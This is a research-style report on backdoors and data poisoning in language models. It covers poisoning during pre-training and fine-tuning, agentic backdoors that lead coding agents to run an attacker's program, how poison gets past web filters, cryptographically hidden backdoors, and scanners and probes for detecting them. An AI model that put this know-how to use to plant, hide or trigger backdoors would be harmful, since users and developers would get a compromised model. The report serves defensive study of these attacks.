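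An attacker who controls only one stage of a model can plant a backdoor in it. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who controlled one middle stage during joint fine-tuning and could see neither the prompts nor the answers. The resulting model complied with 94% of harmful requests that contained a trigger word, compared with about 20% for a model fine-tuned without the attack. Further safety training reduced the figure only to about 60%. However, the model had just 1 billion parameters, and the attacker had a copy of it before the fine-tuning began. No such copy exists when a model is trained from random weights, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a run like Pluralis-8B.

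Other forms of joint fine-tuning have similar problems. In one, participants exchange the model's answers to practice problems and reward the good ones. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, found that attacks using malicious answers could succeed up to 100% of the time within 50 rounds of training. They blocked most of these attacks by checking whether the model was likely to have produced an answer, or by having another language model judge it. The exception was an attack that taught the model to give correct but needlessly long answers.

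*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies groups with no coordinator, in which each participant combines its update with its neighbours'. One malicious participant made its neighbours' models refuse prompts containing a secret trigger 48–63% of the time, although those neighbours had never trained on a poisoned example. A defence called CHORUS, in which each participant screens incoming updates, cut this to at most 2.2% without knowing the trigger. This is the best evidence so far that joint training can resist backdoors as well as junk updates, but the earlier defence Krum also looked strong until researchers designed attacks against it.

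Federated learning clearly benefits hospitals that know one another, since they get a better model without sharing records, and the remaining risk comes from a few partners they can hold to a contract. An open internet run offers users less protection from backdoors, because it replaces one known trainer with a gatekeeper and a changing group of strangers. Neither arrangement helps if the training data is already poisoned when it arrives. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B both learned mainly from public web text, so every participant could have followed the rules and still helped train in a backdoor that an outsider had planted in text posted online.

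## How much training data an attacker must control

An attacker who posts poisoned text on the public web might plant a backdoor in a model even if its trainers are honest and have good security. How much this matters depends on how much text the attacker needs. If a backdoor takes a fixed share of the training data, say 0.1%, the attacker needs more poisoned text as the dataset grows, and the biggest models are the hardest to poison. If it takes a fixed number of documents, a bigger dataset offers no protection. It may even make the attack easier, since a trainer who collects more of the web includes more sites where an attacker can post.

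Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that outsiders could alter web datasets in practice, by buying expired domains that a published dataset still lists or by editing Wikipedia. They estimated that an attacker could change up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) put that much text at about 0.27% of Dolma, a public dataset for training language models. Few attackers could make edits on that scale, so the view that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data was fairly reassuring.

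### 250 documents

Souly and colleagues, who included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that view by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the best model out of a given amount of computation, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500.

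The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers picked this nearly harmless behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be measured only after the developer has taught the model to refuse them.

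To detect gibberish, they used perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the $i$-th of $N$ tokens a probability $p_i$, based on the tokens before it, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point where the text noticeably broke down.

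The increase was over 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. An attacker therefore needs between 100 and 250 documents for this backdoor, and that number did not rise as the models and their datasets grew.

A poisoned document contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens, and the 420,000 planted tokens were 0.00016% of that total. The smallest model was normally trained on 12 billion tokens, so the same documents made up 0.0035% of its data. That share is about 22 times larger, but the effect was much the same. If an attacker needed to control 0.1% of the larger dataset, they would have to plant about 155,000 such documents.

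Nobody has run this test on a model as large as the leading ones. Marin, the academic project, plans to train its 535-billion-parameter model on about 18 trillion tokens, and 250 documents would be 0.0000023% of that. It is unknown whether 250 would still be enough at that scale, though the results up to 13 billion parameters give no sign that the number needed starts to rise.

The researchers also tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German. To save computing time, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway checkpoint that its makers had published. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. Packing many into the same training step made each one less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate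 steps to learn the behaviour. Poison scattered around the web would tend to be spread across many steps anyway.

These results weaken all three positions in the argument about who should train. A developer with good security can still collect poisoned text for its training data. Ten separate suppliers might all collect the same 250 documents, so their risks may not be independent. The fixed number of documents is a particular problem for joint training. Suppose ten organisations each supply a tenth of the 260 billion tokens. One dishonest member would need to poison only 0.0016% of its own contribution, and the other nine members' clean data would do little to dilute the effect.

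### Poisoning the later stages

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where datasets are far smaller. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. One model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it.

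They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the service that OpenAI offers to customers. The language-switching backdoor reached a success rate of 80% with somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The researchers fitted a curve to these runs, in which $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples:

$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{k}}$$

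On this curve, increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds only about five to the number of poisoned examples needed for any given success rate. The curve matches the trend better than the actual number of poisoned examples needed. It puts 80% success at 32 to 37, but the experiments took more.

The number of poisoned samples an attacker needs is also near-constant only for a given backdoor and training method. When Souly and colleagues changed the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest. An outside attacker doesn't control the learning rate and usually doesn't know it.

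Poisoning fine-tuning data takes few examples but usually requires inside access. Outside contractors often produce the data, and an attacker might get access through them. The Emory radiologists' fine-tuning set had 2,000 labelled reports. If their task resembled these, whoever supplied the labels could have planted a backdoor by corrupting fewer than one report in twenty.

*Trained to betray*, by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, can lead coding agents to run an attacker's program. With a poisoned checkpoint, the question of how much data the attacker must control does not arise, because the attacker has already done the training, as in *BadNets*. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which editing fewer than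 ten neurons gave a capable agent a hidden malicious behaviour.

This favours developers who keep their fine-tuning data and checkpoints secure. An organisation that builds a model from strangers' datasets and checkpoints is exposed to attacks that need only a few dozen bad examples, or none.

### Whether clean training washes the poison out

A backdoor planted in pre-training has to survive everything the developer does afterwards. In the experiments on Pythia, training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps slowly reduced the backdoor's success rate. How quickly it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned data into the training set, but they had too few cases to explain why. In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

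Souly and colleagues then imitated safety training. They treated answering in German as the bad behaviour and fine-tuned the poisoned models on German questions with English answers. Fine-tuning on 2,000 such examples nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 brought the backdoor's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

These numbers are encouraging for a developer who trains carefully after pre-training. But the researchers knew what the backdoor did and could write examples that taught the opposite. A real developer would not know which behaviour to train against, although safety training covers many of the obvious candidates. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives a realistic version of this process. Anthropic describes the backdoors in the study as simple, with low-stakes effects.

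### An agent that runs the attacker's program

The October 2026 study *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* attempted a much more dangerous attack. The researchers trained models as agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change that program at any time, so the same backdoor could steal files one month and delete them the next.

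The researchers trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text, and poisoned 0.1% of that text. All later training was clean and consisted of fine-tuning on examples of good answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally rewarding the models for completing tasks on a command line.

They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to put where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was a type of file location that would occur naturally on the target organisation's computers, so the attacker wouldn't have to deliver anything after the model's release. They gave each model about 1,000 test requests per trigger and tried each request 32 times, because an attacker may need only one success.

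| Model size | Natural trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Natural trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least one success in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The figures are averages over three training runs, which varied widely for the middle-sized model with the natural trigger: its 32-try figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. At 4 billion parameters, the range was only 87.9% to 96.7%. On a single try, the largest model still ran the attacker's command about half the time after three rounds of clean training that could have removed the backdoor.

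The rare trigger was much weaker. If the 32 tries were independent, a success rate of 1.8% per try would produce at least one success on far more than 10.5% of requests. The backdoor apparently works repeatedly on a minority of requests and almost never on the rest.

The form of the poisoned documents also affected the success rate. One version imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the attacker's command. The other stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in what looked like technical notes or forum answers. With the natural trigger, the largest model's 32-try success rate was 3.2% for the imitation conversations and 92.7% for the notes and forum answers. The researchers suggest that later training easily overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way but contains nothing that would correct a false belief. The notes and forum answers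 are also harder to filter because they read like ordinary technical writing.

### Comparing the doses

The poison in the main agent experiments amounted to about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much as the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. It was spread over some 500,000 short documents of about 200 tokens each. The researchers also tried smaller doses, mostly in single runs:

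| Model and backdoor | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of training text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, gibberish | 100 | 168,000 | 0.000065% | Failed |
| 13 billion, gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Worked |
| 4 billion, agent, natural trigger | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion, agent, rare trigger | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion, agent, rare trigger | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
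| 4 billion, agent, rare trigger | 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% |

The results for agents are the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 32 tries. They were measured after all the later training, whereas Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish before any of it.

The two studies used documents of different lengths, which helps explain why 250 were enough in one and failed in all five runs that tried them in the other. In the second study, 250 documents contained only 50,000 tokens, less than a third of the dose at which the gibberish attack also failed. A fairer comparison is between Souly and colleagues' 250 long documents and 2,500 short ones, which contain slightly more text. The long documents reliably broke the 13-billion-parameter model's output, but with the rare trigger the short ones made the agent misbehave on only 1.4% of requests, and on 0.07% of single tries.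 With the natural trigger, smaller models given 2,500 documents never ran the command after training was complete.

So an attacker who wants a useful backdoor that survives later training seems to need far more poison than one who wants a model to produce gibberish. The agent study doesn't show whether that larger amount is a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the training data, because its main runs all used the same amount of poison in the same amount of text. One side experiment fits neither rule. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% with the rare trigger. The main runs at that model size averaged 4.0%, although they had ten times as many poisoned documents and a share four times as large. This compares one run with three, so the difference may be chance, but it is a reason not to infer precise thresholds from any of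 these figures.

The natural-trigger result is a buyer's clearest evidence so far that an honest trainer with a clean process could release a dangerous agent. It gives little reason to prefer one way of organising the training over another. A large developer's best hope is to filter its web text more thoroughly than others can, but even a filter that caught 99% of the 500,000 documents would miss 5,000.

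### Getting the poison past the filters

Both studies put the poison directly into the training set. A real attacker has to post it online, and it reaches the training set only if a crawler collects it and the trainer's filters let it through. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the odds of this happening to comments posted under web pages. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many trainers use, and applied the filters used to build Dolma 3, a recent open dataset.

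About 3.4% of the pages had comments. When the researchers substituted their own text for the real comments, it survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. This sounds small, but Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, so comments could reach more of the dataset than someone who rewrote the whole encyclopaedia.

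An attacker who posts only on pages that have comments would need about 6,300 attempts to get 250 through, which automated software could easily make. However, the test comments averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the attack's success depends on the amount of text, matching theirs would take more than 200,000 attempts. Getting through as many documents as the main agent experiments used would take over 12 million attempts, and each comment would have to be several times longer than the test comments.

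An attacker's real odds could be worse, because Graf and colleagues didn't post anything on live websites, where protections against automated posting might have stopped them. Some trainers also have a language model rewrite web text before using it, which can remove poison by accident. In one test, rewriting removed the gibberish backdoor, the type that takes the fewest documents, but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

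Small organisations could strip out comments altogether just as well as large ones. Big commercial developers also have the less welcome advantage of secrecy. Projects that publish their sources and filters, as Marin does with its data recipe, let outsiders check for suspicious material, but they also let an attacker test poisoned text against the filters until it passes. Graf and colleagues leave open how much this would help an attacker. They also warn that models in less common languages may be easier targets, because poisoned text would compete with less genuine text.

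### Evidence that larger models shed more of it

Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text containing comment-style poison, which was meant to make the models favour one brand over a rival without a trigger. Before instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, poison making up 0.1% of the text raised the preference for the chosen brand by 18 to 21 percentage points at every size. Instruction tuning on clean data then reduced the effect from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model, and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest.

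This is the opposite of the trend in the agent study, where the backdoor became more effective as models grew. The two studies measured different things. A slight preference between car makers can show up in many ordinary answers, while an agent's backdoor depends on a trigger that may never appear in clean training data. The model sizes overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, and both studies used models far smaller than the leading ones, so neither is a sound basis for assuming that a much larger model is safer or more vulnerable.

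Graf and colleagues' figures offer some unplanned support for Souly and colleagues on whether the number or the share of poisoned tokens matters. They trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the 65-million-parameter model at a poison rate of 0.01% and the 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% each saw between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens. Before instruction tuning, the preference rose by 9.5 points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger. At ten times those rates, it rose by 18.6 and 17.6 points. The effects are nearly the same within each pair, although the shares differ tenfold. Other pairs match less closely, and the agreement disappears after instruction tuning because the larger models lose more of the preference.

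Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, might seem to point the other way, because in their work the share is what matters. They studied how much poison damages a model's general ability to predict clean text. Writing $\epsilon$ for the share of poison, they define the damage as the relative increase in perplexity and find that it roughly follows

$$\frac{\text{perplexity of poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of clean model}} - 1 \approx C\epsilon^{a}$$

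If training responded smoothly to small changes in the data, $a$ would be 2, and cutting the share of poison to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. In the experiments $a$ was not a whole number, and most of the paper explains mathematically how that can happen. The paper also finds that larger models are more sensitive to this damage.

Halder and colleagues didn't test the fixed-number result, since they didn't measure whether any backdoor worked and they used larger shares of poison than backdoor research does. Their findings are compatible with it, because general quality depends on the share of bad text, while a backdoor can depend on the number of training examples that teach one specific behaviour. If both hold for large models, a trainer who monitors only overall quality would have little chance of noticing a few hundred poisoned documents among billions of clean ones.

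### The DeepSeek R1 claim

In early 2025 a story spread that someone had already poisoned a major model in this way. It came from *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), posted on 6 February on the website of 0DIN, which pays people for reporting flaws in AI systems. The pseudonymous Pliny is well known for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models on GitHub.

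According to the post, DeepSeek's R1 dropped its restrictions after a single prompt that named Pliny and asked the model to look into his work on "liberating" AI models, then do the same to itself. This worked without an internet connection, so the authors concluded that R1 must have learned the jailbreaks from the GitHub collection during training. They called it a confirmed case of data poisoning. They also recall that Dominick Romano, the host of a weekly online discussion about AI, predicted in July 2024 that planted material would take about six months to show up in new models.

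R1's training data may well have included Pliny's public pages, but the evidence for poisoning is weak. Figueroa and Pliny didn't examine DeepSeek's training data, and they describe no control test, such as repeating the prompt with an invented name. If R1 had still complied, the explanation would be that it was easy to jailbreak. Even if the real name made the difference, R1 could have learned who Pliny was from news articles or social media. A model that learned about jailbreaks from online discussion is also different from one in which an attacker has planted a behaviour, although both are problems for the developer.

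Others added to the story as they repeated it. Lakera, an AI security company, later listed it among the striking poisoning incidents of 2025 and said that prompts hidden in GitHub code comments had given the model a backdoor. The original post mentions code only as one of several places where someone could hide such instructions.

The Stack reported that Pliny claimed a similar success against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max. The model's search tool had reportedly found text that Pliny put online months earlier. If so, the text influenced the model through search while it was answering, rather than through its training data. A buyer could prevent that attack by switching off the search tool, but this would not remove a backdoor in the weights.

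The R1 case therefore doesn't support any side in the argument about who should train models. Matsuoka's (2026) broader review, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, covered evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no public case in which a dormant implant in AI agents was later activated and caused large-scale destruction. Matsuoka was looking for that entire sequence, so the finding doesn't rule out that some model now in use contains poison that nobody has triggered.

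## Whether a user can find or remove a backdoor

If users could reliably find any backdoor in a model, it would matter much less who had trained the model. A hospital could download weights from a stranger, scan them, and discard them if the scan found a backdoor. But a user may want to detect a backdoor, identify its trigger, or only remove it, and a method that helps with one of these tasks may be useless for the others.

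Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are impossible to find, but security researchers have built scanners that catch most of the backdoors in their tests. These results are compatible because the proofs concern backdoors that a trainer builds with special care, while the scanners are designed to find the cruder kind that a model learns from poisoned examples.

### A backdoor that works like a signature

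*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company secretly wants to tell customers, for a fee, which tiny details of an application to change, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model always approves the loan.

In the simplest version of the backdoor, the company splits the numbers in an input into $n$ groups, where $n$ might be 2,048. It adds a small circuit to the network that counts the non-negative numbers in each group and overrides the model's answer when the pattern of odd and even counts matches a secret list. An ordinary input matches with probability $2^{-n}$, but the company can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number per group.

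In this version, anyone who has the weights can read the secret list and use the backdoor too. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the list with a digital signature scheme, in which a secret signing key produces a signature for a message and a verification key checks it. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many valid ones.

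The company treats each input as having three parts: the main content $w$, one bit $y$ for the answer it wants, and enough unimportant bits $\sigma$ to hold a signature. If $h$ is the original model, the backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y)\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The two possible answers are 1 and −1. To get the answer it wants, the company signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into $\sigma$. Every input without a valid signature gets the original model's answer.

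If a tester found an input on which the two models disagreed, it would have to contain a valid signature, which the tester would have forged. The bank can therefore run as many tests as is practical without ever seeing a difference. The proof relies only on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also holds for a tester who has the weights, because they contain the verification key but not the signing key.

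Inspecting the weights may still reveal that something is wrong. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if nobody can detect it by querying the model, and white-box undetectable if nobody can detect it even with the weights. The signature backdoor is only black-box undetectable. Its checking circuit sits beside the ordinary network, and an inspector who recognised it could reject the model without knowing how to trigger the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks fit into four layers and would look more natural, but they don't prove that an inspector would miss them.

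Ordinary fine-tuning usually wouldn't remove this backdoor. Training changes a weight according to how much the output depends on it, and on ordinary inputs the signature circuit stays off, so its weights don't change. The paper also describes a way to make any network resist fine-tuning entirely, in which the trainer combines three copies of it by majority vote. Changing a single weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. The output therefore doesn't depend on any single weight, and training changes none of them. A user would probably notice this version, because the model would learn nothing from fine-tuning.

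### When the weights reveal nothing

The 2022 paper also contains a white-box undetectable backdoor, but for a much narrower class of models. These have one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and then leaves alone. Training sets only the final layer, which combines the hidden units' outputs. In the main example, called random Fourier features, each hidden unit computes

$$\phi(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g,x\rangle+b)\big)$$

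Here $g$ is a list of random numbers, $b$ is a random shift, and $\langle g,x\rangle$ means multiplying each number in $g$ by the matching number in the input $x$ and adding up the results.

A dishonest trainer picks a secret list $\omega$ and draws each $g$ from a rigged distribution, so that $\langle g,\omega\rangle$ is always very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $\omega$ to any input then moves every cosine by half a cycle:

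$$\phi(x+\omega)\approx\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g,x\rangle+b)+\pi\big)=-\phi(x)$$

Every hidden unit changes sign, so their weighted sum does too, and the model reverses its answer.

The trainer can plant this backdoor by running the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampering only with the random numbers. The rigged numbers look like ordinary random ones, and anyone who could efficiently tell them apart could also solve lattice problems, which are problems about high-dimensional grids that cryptographers rely on to resist quantum computers. A proof of correct training therefore doesn't rule out this backdoor unless it also covers the random numbers. The user could supply those numbers, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. Having many parties generate the numbers would help only users who choose the data and the algorithm themselves.

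Anyone who sees one input before and after the backdoor change can subtract one from the other to find $\omega$ and use it on every other input. Bogdanov and colleagues add that someone without the secret could manipulate the same model even more effectively, so the secret gives the trainer no real advantage.

Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) later extended white-box undetectability to many networks, including language models, using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) calls the type of obfuscation they need impractical. Even a model without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled circuits for the proof to apply.

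| Backdoor | Models covered | What stays hidden from someone with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Any classifier | Which inputs trigger it |
| Rigged random features (2022) | One hidden layer of random, untrained weights | Whether it exists |
| Obfuscated circuits (2024) | Many networks, including language models | Whether it exists |
| Rigged first layer (2026) | Deep networks with a random, untrained first layer | Whether it exists, even with unlimited computing |

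In the last row, which gives the result of Bogdanov and colleagues, the trainer rigs a first layer that compresses $n$ numbers into $m$. The trainer keeps a secret list $z$ such that the inputs $x$ and $x+z$ produce almost the same output, and can use it to disguise one input as another. Honestly trained models of this type also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. Any test for telling rigged models from honestly trained ones can beat guessing by at most a margin roughly proportional to $\sqrt{m/n}$. The result requires that the inputs be whole numbers and that the later layers neither magnify nor flatten differences very much.

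Two other papers from 2026 study models closer to those people use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* extends one of the 2022 methods to image classifiers with many trained layers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* presents a backdoor for modern classifiers that withstood several defences in tests. Apart from the impractical obfuscation method, none of these white-box results covers an ordinary language model, whose first layer is trained along with the rest.

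### What poisoned examples can't hide

Most attackers in experiments poison the training examples rather than build circuits or rig random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels of such examples can't be as strong as a digital signature.

A backdoor planted through training works only if the trained model can distinguish new triggers from ordinary inputs, so the training process must have learned the rule that defines a trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker had could run the same process and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for any such process to learn, the attacker can't plant the backdoor this way either.

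Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers to learn from, the attacker's models classified 86–94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's classified 85–93%. Under a hard rule, which used all 16 numbers multiplied by secret weights, both sides did no better than guessing, even though the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples. On three published attacks, whose triggers are sentence structures, writing styles or patterns of words, the defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's on average.

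A user who has just downloaded a model has no labelled triggers to learn from. Investigators may get some, but only after an attack has done harm. Kaneko also tested whether a defender could find the triggers in a backdoored model with an existing search tool. This usually worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings and mostly failed with ten. However, the search required the exact sentence that the backdoor produced, which a real user wouldn't know.

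Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover a trainer who writes weights directly or rigs the randomness. It also doesn't cover poisoned inputs optimised around a secret, though Kaneko knows of no attack that uses them to protect a backdoor cryptographically. So a dishonest trainer can, at least in principle, hide a backdoor much better than an outsider who posts ordinary poisoned text, which is a reason to care who trained a model, however good scanners become.

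### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user could also try to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

They give the example of a program that adds two numbers on a circle, as on a clock face, but gets a random 15% of sums wrong. To add $x$ and $y$, the user picks a random number $u$, has the program work out $x+u$ and $y-u$, and then has it add the two results:

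$$(x+u)+(y-u)=x+y$$

Each of the three steps has a 15% chance of error, so the answer is wrong at most 45% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, that answer is very unlikely to be wrong. The program never receives $x$ and $y$ together, so an attacker can't single out that sum.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar methods work when the correct answers nearly follow a linear formula or a polynomial, or belong to a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees. The user only needs to query the model, so the methods would work on a hosted one. But the user has to know that the correct answers have one of these simple structures, and nobody has shown that the correct answers for reading scans or writing code do.

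The 2022 paper suggests a more general remedy, which is to add random noise to an input several times and average the model's answers. This works if the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, but a trainer who expects this defence can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. The 2024 paper points out that the trainer can also corrupt the model's answers for every input close to a chosen target, so that averaging them gives the wrong answer.

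### Searching for the trigger

Defenders of language models usually try to find the backdoor's trigger. They can't try every possibility, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than $3\times10^{22}$ five-token triggers.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that narrows the search. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well and often repeat them, trigger included. The scanner works in stages:

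1. It gives the model nothing except the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it write whatever comes next, under 510 different settings.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the output, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores how the model reacts.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

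The score combines three signs of a trigger. The output becomes more predictable, it differs from what the model would normally write, and the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. To measure this separation, the scanner uses attention, the mechanism that sets how much a model draws on one token when it processes another. For a candidate of $X$ tokens at the start of an input of $N$ tokens, it computes

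$$\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}A_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the average attention from token $i$ to token $j$. A low value means that the rest of the prompt is largely ignoring the candidate.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can set off a backdoor.

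According to Matsuoka, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed-output backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. This is a good result for a method that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. But 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of clearing all 13. Even a 1% rate would produce about 33,000 false alarms across the 3.3 million public model repositories on Hugging Face.

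Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Backdoors with varied output, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct. So the scanner is weakest on backdoors like the one in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, where a coding agent adds many different security flaws. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model that users reach only through a company's servers.

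A trigger can also be a meaning, such as any statement that the year is 2028, with no fixed wording to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers of this kind when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with simple test backdoors and failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method meant to find the general subject of a trigger. For a backdoor triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, the method's top suggestions reportedly included "you are now deployed". None of the suggestions set off the backdoor, but they would help an investigator narrow the search.

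*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares several techniques on a common benchmark, which includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor, and searches for it tended to find jailbreaks instead. Since a clean model can have jailbreaks too, a prompt that makes a model misbehave is weak evidence that someone planted a backdoor.

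Having the weights of a very large model doesn't make a backdoor easy to find. The trading firm Jane Street set a public puzzle with three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Contestants had all the weights and could query the models and read their internal activity. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, lists trying large numbers of varied prompts among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

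### Reading what happens inside the model

A user with the weights can also record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A simple classifier called a linear probe can learn to recognise activations that come before bad behaviour. Matsuoka reports that probes on deliberately backdoored models rated a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of these probes had learned from general pairs of contrasting statements that contained no hint of the trigger.

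A probe like this can raise an alarm when an attacker uses the trigger, so the user doesn't have to find the trigger in advance. The user must run the model on a system that exposes its activations, and decide how many false alarms to tolerate. The evidence comes from models that researchers backdoored themselves, so a subtler backdoor might not produce such a clear signal.

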